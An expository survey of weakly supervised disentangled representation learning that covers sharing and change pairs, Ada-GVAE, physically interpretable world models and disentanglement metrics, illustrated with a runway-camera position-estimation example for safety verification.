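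The intersection rule lets a team combine imprecise data. Suppose some pairs share offset and yaw, and others share offset and time of day. The first kind gives consistency for {offset, yaw} and the second for {offset, time}, so together they give consistency for offset alone.

### Why sharing pairs give half of disentanglement

Shu and colleagues prove that labels, sharing pairs and rankings for a factor each guarantee its consistency, provided that the model exactly reproduces the distribution of the supervised data. For sharing pairs, the model generates its own pairs by keeping $z_I$ fixed and drawing the rest of the code twice. The two offsets are equal in every real pair, so they are also equal in the generated pairs if the distributions match. This equality is the definition of consistency.

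Rankings require one more step, to show that codes with the same offset coordinate produce the same offset. Suppose two such codes produced different offsets. Because the generator is continuous, a small change to each code could then put their coordinates in the opposite order to their offsets. Such pairs would occur with positive probability and contradict the rankings.

The kinds of label differ in how precisely they determine the relation between a code and its factor. Measured values make the offset code equal to the offset in metres. Rankings only make it an increasing function of the offset, and with sharing pairs it can be any invertible function of the offset.

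None of the three kinds of label guarantees restrictiveness. Suppose the sun is equally likely to be at any bearing from the runway's direction, whatever the aircraft's yaw. One model encodes the yaw and the sun's bearing from the runway. A second model encodes the yaw and the sun's bearing from the aircraft's nose, which is the first bearing minus the yaw. The second encoding is natural for a camera, since the camera turns with the nose. For any given yaw, both bearings are uniform over the full circle, so the two models produce the same pictures and the same sharing pairs for yaw.

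Both codes are consistent for yaw. But if an engineer changes the rival code's yaw coordinate by 10 degrees and leaves its style coordinate alone, the sun also moves 10 degrees around the runway, so changing the yaw coordinate has altered style. Shu and colleagues prove that consistency does not prevent this in general, using a similar example in which one factor is an angle and the generator rotates two other factors by that angle. Labels and rankings do not rule out the rival in their example either.

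Change pairs have the complementary effect. A pair that differs only in yaw shares all the other factors, so it gives consistency for those factors as a group, and therefore restrictiveness for yaw.

### What happened in 864 models

Shu and colleagues tested these predictions on Shapes3D, a set of synthetic images of an object in a room. The images vary in six factors: floor colour, wall colour, object colour, object size, object type and viewing angle. They trained generative adversarial networks, in which a generator is trained against a second network that learns to distinguish the generator's output from real data.

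Each of the 864 models had supervision aimed at one factor. Labels, sharing pairs, change pairs and rankings accounted for 192 models each, with 32 training configurations for each of the six factors. The other 96 models tested the intersection rule for restrictiveness, using two sets of pairs. Several factors changed at once in each set, but only one factor changed in both.

The supervised factor generally scored highest on the property the theory predicted. The intersection rule held in five of six settings. In the sixth, some configurations failed to reproduce the training distribution, but the problem disappeared when the researchers fixed one detail of the network. Separate experiments on five data sets used sharing pairs, change pairs or rankings for every factor and produced consistently high disentanglement scores.

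Across the 864 models, consistency and restrictiveness were strongly correlated, even though each model had been trained for only one of them. The supervision doesn't guarantee this, so Shu and colleagues attribute it to a built-in tendency of the networks, which they could not explain. They suspect that this tendency led earlier researchers to believe that labels or sharing pairs for one factor were enough to disentangle it. A team working with runway pictures might benefit from the same tendency, but would have to test for it before relying on it in a safety case.

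### Pairs with an unknown change

Sharing and change pairs require someone to know which factor stayed the same or changed. Locatello and colleagues (2020) prove that knowing only how many factors changed can be enough. In their model, the first picture comes from $d$ independent factors. The second keeps a random set $S$ of them and redraws the other $k$. The training algorithm receives the two pictures and $k$, but not $S$.

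Their Theorem 1 concludes that any model of this form that exactly matches the distribution of pairs recovers every factor, up to reordering and elementwise functions. The factors must be continuous, and the map from factors to pictures smooth and invertible. The shared sets must also meet a coverage condition. If $S$ and $S'$ are two independent draws of the shared set, then for every factor $i$

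$$P(S \cap S' = \{i\}) > 0$$

The proof first considers pairs that all share the same set of factors. The coordinates that agree within those pairs can depend only on the shared factors, and the coordinates that differ can depend only on the redrawn factors. This separates the shared factors from the redrawn ones but may leave the factors within each group mixed. A second shared set groups the factors differently, and if the two shared sets have exactly one factor in common, a single coordinate has to encode it.

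For example, there might be four factors, offset (1), yaw (2), the sun (3) and the surface (4), with two changing in each pair. If the shared sets are {1,2}, {2,3}, {3,4} and {4,1}, each factor is the only overlap between some two sets, as 2 is between {1,2} and {2,3}, so the condition holds. If the only shared sets are {1,2} and {3,4}, two draws have either two factors in common or none, and the theorem does not apply.

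Recovery can fail in that second case because the rotated model, which mixes offset and yaw into offset′ and yaw′, still fits every pair. When a pair shares offset and yaw, it also shares offset′ and yaw′, and when offset and yaw are both redrawn, so are both mixtures. More pairs of the same kind would not rule out the rotated model.

The condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. When only one of four factors changes, each shared set has three members, and any two of these sets have at least two factors in common. The theorem as stated excludes this case, but the first part of its proof already isolates the factor that changed, so it is enough that each factor sometimes changes alone. In experiments on images of a robot arm, Locatello and colleagues obtained better disentanglement when fewer factors changed.

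Pairs of video frames do not always separate every factor. Between two frames of one landing, offset and yaw both change, while the weather and the runway stay the same. Such pairs can separate content from style, but not offset from yaw. For that, the team would need pairs in which only one of the two changes.

### Repeated actions

The theorem of Locatello and colleagues assumes independent factors, so it does not cover offset and yaw in a crosswind. Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2022), in *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations*, remove that assumption by using actions. Each scene has factors $v$, and action $k$ adds a fixed but unknown vector $\delta_k$ to them. The same actions apply to every scene. Training looks for an encoder $f$ and guessed steps $\delta'_k$ such that

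$$f(\tilde{x}_k) = f(x) + \delta'_k$$

where $x$ and $\tilde{x}_k$ are the pictures before and after the action. The guessed steps must point in as many independent directions as there are factors, because otherwise a constant code with steps of zero would satisfy the equation.

If moving a metre to the right changes the code by the same amount wherever the aircraft starts, the code should be a straight-line function of metres. Adding a ripple that repeats every metre would also meet this condition, but a technical assumption rules it out. If the true steps also cover every direction, the encoder recovers the factors up to an affine transformation. If each action changes only one factor and each guessed step does too, the encoder recovers the factors up to reordering and rescaling, which would satisfy Valentin's metric condition.

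Actions may also change a block of several factors at once. If the blocks are separate, Ahuja and colleagues recover each one up to an affine mixture. If the blocks overlap, the factors in the overlap separate from the rest, so actions on the blocks {1,2}, {2,3}, {3,4} and {4,1} again isolate all four factors. The training algorithm must then be given which actions affect the same block, or find this out through a search that takes a lot of computation. With blocks of $p$ factors arranged in this way, the theorem requires $p \times d$ actions instead of $d$.

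In tests by Ahuja and colleagues on images of two to four balls, the average correlation between learned and true coordinates was at least 0.975 when each action moved one coordinate. It fell to between 0.71 and 0.87 when the actions moved overlapping pairs of neighbouring coordinates, although the theory predicts perfect recovery. When one ball moved, the encoder's estimate of that ball's position moved about half as far, and the estimates for the other balls moved slightly the opposite way. The researchers showed that training can settle at this wrong solution.

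A runway team could move the camera sideways and turn it by a fixed angle at every site. But the theorem also requires actions that change each style factor by a fixed amount, and for weather that is possible only in a simulator.

A weaker form of action only changes how often different values occur. In *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) tested this on simulated pictures of a robot arm with six joints. In the favourable case, they had two data sets for each joint that differed only in the distribution of that joint's angle. They trained without measured angles, then used 1,000 measured samples to set the scale of each coordinate.

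The result gives a rough estimate of how many measurements the weak labels can replace. On three joints, the model trained with weak labels had about the same errors as a supervised model trained on 5% of the measured poses, or about 6,500 poses. On the other three, its errors were larger. For the first joint, both models had a typical error of about 16 degrees, compared with about 3 degrees for the supervised model trained on all the measurements.

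When an unknown group of factors changes in each data set, Acartürk and colleagues can guarantee only that the affected factors separate as a block from the rest. This guarantee also requires further conditions on how the factors influence one another.

### The runway with sharing pairs for offset and yaw

Suppose the team follows Valentin's design and has one set of pairs that share the offset and another that share the yaw, with everything else varying within each pair. The team has no supervision for style. The calculus then gives the following.

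1. The pairs give $C(\text{offset})$ and $C(\text{yaw})$, for both the encoder and the generator.
2. By the union rule, they give $C(\text{offset, yaw})$.
3. By the complement rule, they give $R(\text{style})$.

For the encoder, the first step means that the offset code depends only on the offset, and the yaw code only on the yaw. For the generator, the third step means that changing the style codes does not change the offset or yaw in the picture. Changing the offset code does not change the yaw either, because yaw is consistent. But none of this guarantees $R(\text{offset, yaw})$, so changing a content code may still alter style, as happened when changing the yaw code moved the sun.

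Prediction needs only the encoder's half, because the head takes only the content codes as input. These codes keep all the information about offset and yaw, because exact matching makes each code an invertible function of its factor. The head must still learn these two functions from measured positions, and nothing guarantees that they are close to straight lines. The derivation therefore establishes Valentin's condition on style but not the one on distance.

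Pairs that share both offset and yaw would give the second and third steps but not the first. The content block would still not vary with style, but it could mix offset and yaw nonlinearly, and the head would have to undo that mixing.

A verification tool can use the generator for a proof over all styles by fixing a range for the content codes and letting the style codes take every value. For the proof to hold, the correct answer must not change as the style codes vary, which $R(\text{style})$ guarantees. The generated pictures must also include every style that can occur at each position, which exact matching guarantees even if the content codes alter style. In the rival code above, for example, the sun's bearings from the nose and from the runway both cover the full circle at every yaw.

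A proof over only some styles also needs $C(\text{style})$, which is equivalent to $R(\text{offset, yaw})$, so that a range of style codes has the same meaning at every position. Suppose the team wants to cover the sun within 45 degrees either side of the runway's direction, and sets the rival's style code to run from −45 to 45. This is correct at zero yaw, but at a yaw of 15 degrees the generated pictures have the sun between −30 and 60 degrees from the runway. The proof would then miss a third of the bearings on one side while appearing to cover them all.

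Pairs of images that share all style factors and differ only in content would provide this missing property. Two cameras mounted on one vehicle at different offsets and angles, and triggered together, can produce pairs that nearly meet this requirement. They record the same weather, light and tarmac, and the team doesn't need to measure either camera's position. Frames from a single video are less suitable because the aircraft also moves along the runway and passes new markings.

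### Where the guarantees stop

All the guarantees based on distribution matching require an exact match, which finite data and imperfect training never provide. A close match may not be nearly as good. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that, for the class of models it covers, two models can have almost the same distribution, as measured by KL divergence, but entirely dissimilar representations. It also proves that closeness under a different measure does imply that the representations are similar up to a linear transformation. So a low training loss does not by itself show that a team has nearly met a theorem's conditions.

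In a more restricted setting, there is a bound on how much style leaks into the content code. Hua, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SplitJEPA*, assume that training has already recovered all the factors up to a rotation. Let $A$ be the matrix by which style enters the content code, $\varepsilon$ the average squared disagreement between the content codes of two pictures that share content, and $\mu$ the smallest average squared change in style within pairs, taken over all directions. Then

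$$\|A\|_F \le \sqrt{\varepsilon / \mu}$$

where the left side is the root of the summed squares of the entries of $A$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\mu = 0.25$, the leakage is at most 0.2. If $\mu$ is 0, there is no bound. That happens when some style factor, or some fixed combination of them, never changes within a pair. If both pictures in every pair come from the same runway, for instance, the texture of the tarmac can pass for content.

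The guarantees also cover only combinations of factors that can occur in the training data. If no training picture contains snow, consistency does not constrain how the offset code responds to snow. The same problem arises when each factor varies but some combinations are missing. Suppose, in an extreme form of the shadow example, that every picture taken left of centre comes from the morning and every other picture from the afternoon. Redrawing the style for a given offset then never changes morning to afternoon, so an encoder that uses the shadows to tell left from right still counts as consistent. A few afternoon pictures from the left would rule out this encoder in theory, but they might have little influence on training.

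Gaps in the support can also make some rules of the calculus fail. The intersection rule and the union rule for restrictiveness assume that any combination of factors can be reached from any other by changing a few factors at a time without leaving the support. Suppose pilots always steer back towards the centreline, so the nose points right when the aircraft is left of centre and left when it is right of centre. Changing only the offset or only the yaw cannot lead from one group of pictures to the other. The runway derivation still holds despite this gap, because the union rule for consistency and the complement rule do not need the assumption.

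## Training a model on pairs of observations

In theory, pairs of observations can be enough to recover every factor even without knowing which factors changed, but the theorem assumes unlimited data, a perfect fit and a known number of changed factors. Locatello and colleagues therefore designed a practical method, the adaptive group VAE (Ada-GVAE), which works with limited data. It estimates which factors each pair shares, using only the pairing as supervision.

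### One pair, step by step

Ada-GVAE is a β-VAE that processes two pictures at a time. Suppose its code has five coordinates, and both pictures show the aircraft at the same offset on the same runway, but the yaw and the sun's position differ. One training step goes as follows.

1. The encoder maps each picture to a mean and a standard deviation for every coordinate.
2. For each coordinate $i$, the method computes the KL divergence $\delta_i$ between the two pictures' distributions. If both have standard deviation $\sigma$, this is $(\mu_i - \mu'_i)^2 / 2\sigma^2$.
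3. It sets a threshold halfway between the largest and the smallest divergence, $\tau = \frac{1}{2}(\max_i \delta_i + \min_i \delta_i)$.
4. It treats every coordinate below the threshold as shared, and gives both pictures the same distribution there, with the average of the two means and the average of the two variances.
5. It draws a code for each picture from the resulting distributions and decodes both codes.
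6. It scores the result and adjusts the encoder and decoder to improve the score.

The table works through one pair with invented numbers, using a standard deviation of 0.2 throughout.

| Coordinate | Mean, first picture | Mean, second picture | Divergence | Means after step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.125 | 0.55 for both |
| 2 | −0.30 | 0.50 | 8.0 | unchanged |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.5 | 1.10 for both |
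| 4 | 0.20 | −0.40 | 4.5 | unchanged |
| 5 | −0.70 | −0.66 | 0.02 | −0.68 for both |

The threshold is (8.0 + 0.02)/2 = 4.01, so the method averages coordinates 1, 3 and 5 and leaves 2 and 4 unchanged. If this encoder already stores yaw in coordinate 2 and the sun in coordinate 4, the guess is right.

The score is the β-VAE objective summed over the two pictures:

$$\sum_{m=1}^{2} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{\tilde q(z|x_m)}\left[\log p(x_m|z)\right] - \beta\, D_{KL}\left(\tilde q(z|x_m)\,\|\,p(z)\right) \Big)$$

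Here $\tilde q(z|x_m)$ is the encoder's distribution for picture $x_m$ after the averaging in step 4. Locatello and colleagues also tested Ada-ML-VAE, a variant that multiplies the two distributions instead of averaging them, which gives more weight to the more certain one. Ada-GVAE did as well or better.

### Why averaging separates the factors

Averaging gives a shared coordinate the same value for both pictures, so the decoder cannot use it to reconstruct their differences. The other coordinates must encode those differences. Penalizing the gap between the coordinate's two values instead would be a weaker constraint, because the encoder could leave a small gap for the decoder to amplify.

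Suppose yaw leaks into the offset coordinate, so that coordinate 1 stores offset/10 + 0.3 × yaw/15, while coordinate 2 stores yaw/15 correctly. Both pictures show an offset of 2 metres, but the yaw is −4.5 degrees in the first and 7.5 degrees in the second. Coordinate 1 is then 0.11 for the first picture and 0.35 for the second. This difference is small compared with the change in coordinate 2, so the method replaces both values with their average, 0.23. When the decoder subtracts the yaw's contribution, it gets an offset of 3.2 metres for the first picture and 0.8 metres for the second, and draws both runways in the wrong place. Training can lower this error by reducing the leak. If coordinate 1 stored only the offset, it would be 0.2 for both pictures, and averaging would not change it.

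### Where the threshold goes wrong

The threshold always lies between the smallest and largest divergences, so unless they are all equal, the method averages at least one coordinate, even when every factor has changed. In that case, if the five divergences are 8, 4.5, 6, 5 and 3, the threshold is 5.5, and the method wrongly averages the second, fourth and fifth coordinates. If one of them stores the offset, the decoder receives the same offset for two pictures taken at different offsets. Training can then reduce the error by moving information about the offset into the coordinates that were not averaged, which mixes the factors.

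Two pictures from unrelated flights are likely to differ in everything, so two frames from one landing make a better pair.

The rule can also fail on pairs that do share factors. Locatello and colleagues remark that it always finds the right number of changed factors once the encoder is disentangled, but this also requires the changes to be of similar size. The divergence grows with the square of the shift. If the standard deviations are equal and the smallest divergence is near zero, a coordinate falls below the threshold when it moves less than about 71% as far as the one that moves most. In the table, coordinate 4 moved by 0.6 and was not averaged. Had it moved by 0.5, its divergence would have been 3.1, and the method would have treated a real change in the sun as no change.

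The rule also permits some entangled codes. The code $(a+b,\ a-b)$, where $a$ is offset/10 and $b$ is yaw/15, is again an example. If only the yaw changes, both coordinates change by the same amount and both changes exceed the threshold, so the method averages neither coordinate and the decoder can redraw both pictures perfectly. Training on such a pair therefore does not push the model to separate the two factors. If the number of changed factors were instead fixed at one, the method would have to average one of the two coordinates, and the redrawn pictures would be wrong. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove recovery for arbitrary data when they estimate the number of changed factors, and they rely on experiments to show that the method works.

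### What happened in 15,000 models

The researchers trained 6,000 models on pairs and compared them with 9,000 models trained using the six unsupervised methods from their earlier study. Four of the five data sets contain images of simple shapes, cars, toys or rendered rooms, and the fifth contains photographs of a real robot arm. The researchers knew every factor in these data sets, so they made each pair by choosing an image, giving some of its factors new random values and looking up the image with those values. In some experiments only one factor could change, and in others any number could change as long as at least one stayed the same.

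When the number of changes per pair was random, the models trained on pairs clearly outperformed the unsupervised ones on disentanglement scores. They remained competitive even when the researchers used the true factors to pick the best unsupervised models. A β of 1, which gives the ordinary VAE objective, usually worked best, whereas unsupervised β-VAEs often need a much larger value. This suggests that training on pairs produced the disentanglement that unsupervised models get from a stronger penalty, without the blurred pictures that penalty causes.

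The researchers chose among their paired models by reconstruction loss alone, without factor labels. In their earlier, unsupervised study, no label-free measure had identified the good models. With pairs, however, entanglement often makes the reconstructions worse, as with the leaking offset coordinate above, so a higher loss can indicate entanglement. Models with a lower loss also tended to support more accurate predictions of the factors. A runway team could therefore train with several random seeds and have a reason to prefer the model with the lowest loss.

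Pairs with few changes gave better results in the experiments. Knowing which factor changed also generally helped when it was the only one. But when several factors changed and the researchers identified only one of them for the older, non-adaptive methods, performance fell, especially on data sets with many factors. These methods average every coordinate except the one for the named factor, so they erase the other changes. If both the yaw and the light changed, a team may do better to let Ada-GVAE estimate the changes than to label the pair "only the yaw changed".

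The researchers generated all these pairs from factors they could redraw independently and exactly. Nobody can redraw the factors of a real runway this way, and Locatello and colleagues left tests on data with unobserved factors to future work.

### Valentin's version with known shared factors

Valentin adapts the method to pairs with a known shared factor. Each pair comes with a set $S$ of shared content factors, usually just the offset or just the yaw. The method averages only the coordinates in $S$, so it needs no threshold. This also rules out the encoding $(a+b,\ a-b)$. If a pair shares only the offset, the method averages the offset coordinate regardless of its divergence, and a coordinate that stores $a+b$ produces a bad reconstruction.

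The content block has exactly one coordinate per content factor, and the style block has more coordinates than there are obvious style factors. A style factor that is the same in both pictures causes no problem, because the encoder can give it the same code twice.

The training objective doesn't use position values, but the procedure Valentin describes still needs them, because it involves collecting pictures annotated with their content factors and then searching for pairs that match in one factor. A team can avoid measuring positions only by arranging the scenes so that the two pictures in each pair match in one factor.

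### A prediction without position labels

Valentin also proposes a head that needs no labelled positions. The thesis assumes that each content factor is spread uniformly over its operating range in the training pictures. The KL term meanwhile pulls the distribution of each code coordinate towards a standard normal. The prediction is

$$y = \Phi(z)(b - a) + a$$

where $z$ is the encoder's mean for the coordinate, $\Phi$ is again the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable, and $a$ and $b$ are now the lower and upper ends of the range.

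The formula converts a code's rank among the training pictures into an offset. If the code always increases with the offset, the share of training pictures with a code below $z$ equals the share with an offset below $y$, the offset that corresponds to $z$. The first share is $\Phi(z)$ when the codes are exactly standard normal, and the second is $(y-a)/(b-a)$ when the offsets are exactly uniform. Setting the two equal gives the formula. For $z = 0.5$ and a range of 10 metres either way, $\Phi(0.5)$ is 0.691, and the predicted offset is 0.691 × 20 − 10, or about 3.8 metres.

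The code might equally well decrease with the offset. The same aircraft then gets $z = -0.5$, and the formula places it at −3.8 metres, on the wrong side of the centreline. The pairs do not determine which case holds. If the encoder reverses the sign of a coordinate and the decoder reverses it back, every reconstruction stays the same. The KL term is also unchanged, because it depends on the square of the mean, and averaging two reversed values gives the reversed average. Valentin notes this in a footnote and proposes adding one pair per content factor in which the picture with the much larger value is known. If the codes have the opposite order, the team replaces $\Phi(z)$ with $1 - \Phi(z)$.

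An incorrect assumption about the spread is harder to notice. Suppose the pilots keep close to the centreline, so the offsets in the training pictures follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 metres. A code that increases with the offset and has a standard normal distribution must then be the offset divided by 3. A code of 0.5 means 1.5 metres, but the formula still gives 3.8 metres. The training loss does not reveal the error, because the decoder can learn any relation between the code and the picture. The team could replace the uniform distribution in the formula with the real one, but would first have to measure a representative sample of positions. It could also stage the training pictures so that they cover the range evenly.

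The formula also requires the code to be monotonic, meaning that it always rises or always falls with the offset. Valentin argues that the noise in a VAE's code encourages monotonicity through its smoothing effect. The argument is plausible but informal, and the thesis proposes the head without testing it on runway pictures.

Valentin estimates the error in the same way, by multiplying the encoder's standard deviation by the formula's slope, $\Phi'(z)(b-a)$. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the estimate is 0.7 metres at $z = 0.5$ and 0.1 metres at $z = 2$, near the edge of the range. A wrong spread therefore distorts both the position and the stated uncertainty.

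### Interval labels and equations of motion

More recent work uses sequences of pictures, which also contain information about motion. Much of this work concerns world models, which encode the current picture, predict how the code will change after an action, and decode the result to predict the next picture.

Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, call such a model physically interpretable if some function $m$ maps its code to the physical state and satisfies

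$$m(\text{dyn}(z)) = \text{dyn}_{\text{phys}}(m(z))$$

where $\text{dyn}$ is the model's prediction of the next code and $\text{dyn}_{\text{phys}}$ is the true motion. Predicting the next code and then reading off the position must give the same answer as reading off the position and then applying the laws of motion. This matters for verification because, as Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, point out, a guarantee over codes without physical meaning leaves unclear which conditions it covers.

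One of the four principles is to combine every available kind of label. Engineers can use exact positions where they have them and ranges where they don't. They can also penalise jerky motion with the term $\sum_t \|p_t - 2p_{t+1} + p_{t+2}\|^2$, where $p_t$ is the position at step $t$. The term is zero when the position changes at a constant rate. In the runway example, the term would discourage estimated offsets that jump between frames, but it could not correct estimates that are always a metre too far left.

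Peper and colleagues tested their principles on two simple simulations: Cart Pole, in which a moving cart balances a pole, and Lunar Lander. Weak physical supervision, such as velocities calculated from labelled positions and angles, improved predictions of the physical state at every time horizon they tried.

Another principle is to divide the decoder into smaller ones that each generate part of the image, since small networks are easier to verify. In Lunar Lander, three small decoders had 78% fewer parameters than one large decoder, but the mean squared error of the images rose from 0.19 to 0.31. In Cart Pole, the small decoders had 28% fewer parameters and the error rose from 0.029 to 0.052. Unlike the large decoder, the small ones also received the exact physical state as input, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dividing the decoder.

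In *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2024) trained a full system on imprecise labels. For each quantity at each time step, they took an interval whose width was 0, 5 or 10% of the quantity's range, shifted its centre at random by up to half that width, and drew 50 samples from it. For an offset between −10 and 10 metres, the 10% setting gives an interval 2 metres wide, centred up to 1 metre from the true value. Training pulls the physical part of the code towards the average of the samples. The system also uses the known form of the equations of motion and learns their unknown constants, such as the mass of the pole.

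Mao and colleagues describe this supervision as weaker than ordinary noisy labels, because training has access only to samples from an unknown distribution. However, the loss uses only the average of those samples, so it works much like regression on a noisy measurement, and at a width of 0 the label is exact. The labels need not be precise, but the experiments used many of them. Each of the three test environments had 60,000 sequences of at least 50 steps, all labelled. The random errors centre on zero, so they tend to cancel over many frames, but if a misaligned positioning receiver always read half a metre too far left, the encoder would learn that error.

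The three environments were Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Donkey Car, a platform for small self-driving cars. The researchers compared encoders trained in one stage with encoders trained in two. In two-stage training, the first stage learns to redraw pictures and the second extracts the physical state. The researchers also compared continuous codes with discrete codes drawn from a fixed list of 512 entries. The two-stage model with the discrete code inferred the physical state most accurately from a single picture, and the researchers recommend it for its stable predictions over 30 steps. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, the learned constants were close to the true ones. In Donkey Car the true constants are unknown, so the researchers could check only that the predictions were stable and plausible.

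They also gave the redrawn pictures to each environment's existing controller and checked whether it still chose the right action.

| Model and environment | Exact labels | 5% intervals | 10% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage, discrete: Cart Pole | 97.2% | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| Two-stage, discrete: Lunar Lander | 91.5% | 88.6% | 84.5% |
| One-stage, continuous: Cart Pole | 98.0% | 96.5% | 94.0% |
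| One-stage, continuous: Lunar Lander | 93.0% | 90.5% | 87.1% |

The recommended model did slightly worse than the one-stage continuous model in every comparison here and in Donkey Car. The best model for estimating a state may therefore not be the best for generating pictures, and a runway system that uses its decoder for verification would need to do both well. Mao and colleagues expect accuracy to fall if the assumed equations omit an important effect, such as tyre slip. They left tests under distribution shift to future work.

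### Recordings grouped by system

*Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a label that is much easier to obtain, namely which recordings came from the same physical system. The data were simulations of fluids and other changing fields. Systems in a family obey the same equation but differ in hidden constants, such as a fluid's viscosity.

An encoder reads one recording and outputs a short code. A second network uses that code to predict another recording of the same system, begun from a different state. Details of the first recording's starting state don't help predict the second, so training favors a code that holds only what the two recordings share. This applies the idea of a sharing pair to the system's constants as a group. The researchers lengthened the code until extra coordinates brought no clear improvement or went unused,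 and the chosen length matched the number of hidden constants in all three main cases.

| System | Hidden constants | Code length | Error with the code | Error without it | Error using past states instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers' equation (a simple fluid model) | 1 | 1 | 17.6% | 27.6% | 62.9% |
| Flow past a cylinder | 1 | 1 | 29.9% | 36.1% | 31.6% |
| FitzHugh–Nagumo (a model of nerve impulses) | 2 | 2 | 2.5% | 7.3% | 46.7% |

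The errors are relative and measured after 50 predicted steps, for systems from the training set with new starting or inflow conditions. The advantage for the cylinder is small compared with the variation across runs and test recordings.

In the nerve model, a quadratic function of the two code coordinates predicted the two true constants with an $R^2$ of 0.994 on systems outside the training set. The code therefore contains both constants, but each coordinate may mix them, since the function can combine the coordinates to recover each constant. Such mixing would be expected because the paired recordings always share both constants. Chen and colleagues do not prove identifiability, and fitting the function required the true constants of the training systems.

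For Burgers' equation, a version of the model trained to predict only one step ahead learned nearly the same code for every viscosity, because viscosity mainly affects a small region around a shock front and hardly changes the average one-step error. Its one-step error was lower than the successful model's (3.5% against 4.5%), but its error after 50 steps was 61.5%. Correct grouping is therefore not enough if the prediction task barely depends on the hidden factor, and training loss can be low even when the code fails to capture that factor.

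A runway team could, with almost no effort, group its pictures by the landing they came from. Like pairs of video frames, these groups could help the model learn the style block but would not separate offset from yaw.

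## Measuring whether the factors were recovered

To check whether an encoder has separated the factors, a team has to run it on test images whose factor values are known and compare the code with those values. Researchers have proposed many scores for this. Most run from 0 to 1, but a change to the code that lowers one score may not affect another, so the same code can score 1 on one and 0 on another.

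### Four common scores

Suppose the test pictures have $d$ known factors, $v_1$ to $v_d$, and the code has $m$ coordinates. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) gives each factor its own coordinate, choosing the pairs so that the correlations, ignoring sign, have the largest possible sum. It then averages them:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{d}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left|\text{corr}(v_i, z_{\pi(i)})\right|$$

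Here $\pi(i)$ is the coordinate paired with factor $i$. With ordinary (Pearson) correlation, MCC equals 1 only if the code matches the factors up to reordering and rescaling. Spearman correlation compares ranks, so it also gives 1 to a coordinate that stores the cube of its factor. Some papers, such as *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026), report both. *Score Matched Neural Exponential Families for Likelihood-Free Inference* (2020) describes a "weak" version that first applies the best linear map to the code, so linear mixing does not lower the score. Interpreting an MCC therefore requires knowing which version was used.

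Linear $R^2$ is the linear probe score, averaged over the factors and computed on held-out pictures. It measures recovery only up to an affine transformation, so it cannot distinguish separate factors from a linear mixture of them.

DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, three scores that Eastwood and Williams introduced in 2018. A probe predicts each factor from the whole code. Let $R_{ij}$ be the importance of coordinate $i$ for predicting factor $j$, scaled so that the importances for each factor add up to 1. The disentanglement score measures how far each coordinate's importance is concentrated on one factor:

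$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \rho_i\Big(1 + \sum_{j=1}^{d} P_{ij}\log_d P_{ij}\Big), \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_k R_{ik}}, \qquad \rho_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_j R_{ij}$$

Completeness applies the same idea to factors, measuring whether one coordinate is enough to predict each of them, and informativeness is the accuracy of the probe. In *DCI-ES*, Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) proved two results for the case where all three scores equal 1 and there are as many coordinates as factors. If the probe is linear and every variable has the same scale, the coordinates recover the factors up to reordering and sign. If the probe is nonlinear, they recover the factors elementwise, provided that zero importance always means the probe ignores the coordinate. Some common importance measures do not meet that condition.

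The mutual information gap (MIG), from Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, uses mutual information $I$, the amount that one variable reveals about another. For each factor, it subtracts the second most informative coordinate from the most informative one:

$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{1}{H(v_k)}\Big(I(z_{j(k)}; v_k) - \max_{j \neq j(k)} I(z_j; v_k)\Big)$$

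Here $j(k)$ is the most informative coordinate for factor $k$, and $H(v_k)$ is the factor's entropy, the most information any coordinate could contain about it. Applying an invertible function to each coordinate separately does not change MIG, because it leaves mutual information unchanged. Rotations lower MIG because they spread a factor over several coordinates.

The table shows scores for four runway codes. Here $a$ is offset/10 and $b$ is yaw/15, and the two are independent and evenly spread from −1 to 1. The DCI column uses a linear probe.

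| Code | MCC (Pearson) | Linear $R^2$ | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(a,\ b)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $(a^3,\ b)$ | 0.96 | 0.92 | 1 |
| $(a+0.3b,\ b)$ | 0.98 | 1 | 0.58 |
| $(a+b,\ a-b)$ | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, each factor is half the sum or half the difference of the coordinates, so all four importances are one half and the disentanglement score is 0. The MIG is also 0, because both coordinates carry the same amount of information about each factor.

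The third code, in which yaw leaks into the offset coordinate, gets a higher MCC than the second, which keeps the factors separate but distorts one of them. DCI ranks the two codes correctly but gives the lower score to the wrong coordinate in the third. To predict the offset, the probe subtracts 0.3 times the second coordinate from the first. The second coordinate therefore matters for both factors and scores 0.31, although it stores only yaw. The first coordinate, which contains the leak, matters only for the offset and scores a perfect 1. An engineer who used these per-coordinate scores to pick clean coordinates would keep the one with the leak.

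Other constructed examples show similar errors. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) describes a code that meets the paper's criterion for disentanglement but scores only 0.6 on DCI. *Enriching Disentanglement* (2023) has a modularity criterion that requires each part of a code to respond only to its own factor. The paper includes codes that fail this criterion but score 1.00 on both MIG and DCI disentanglement.

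### How each score fails

In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested the scores systematically. They reviewed 62 conference papers on recovering latent factors and found that 25 used MCC, 9 used $R^2$ and 2 used DCI. In their own experiments, they drew random factor values and computed each code from them with a known formula instead of training an encoder, so any wrong score was due to the metric. Most experiments used five factors and 1,000 samples.

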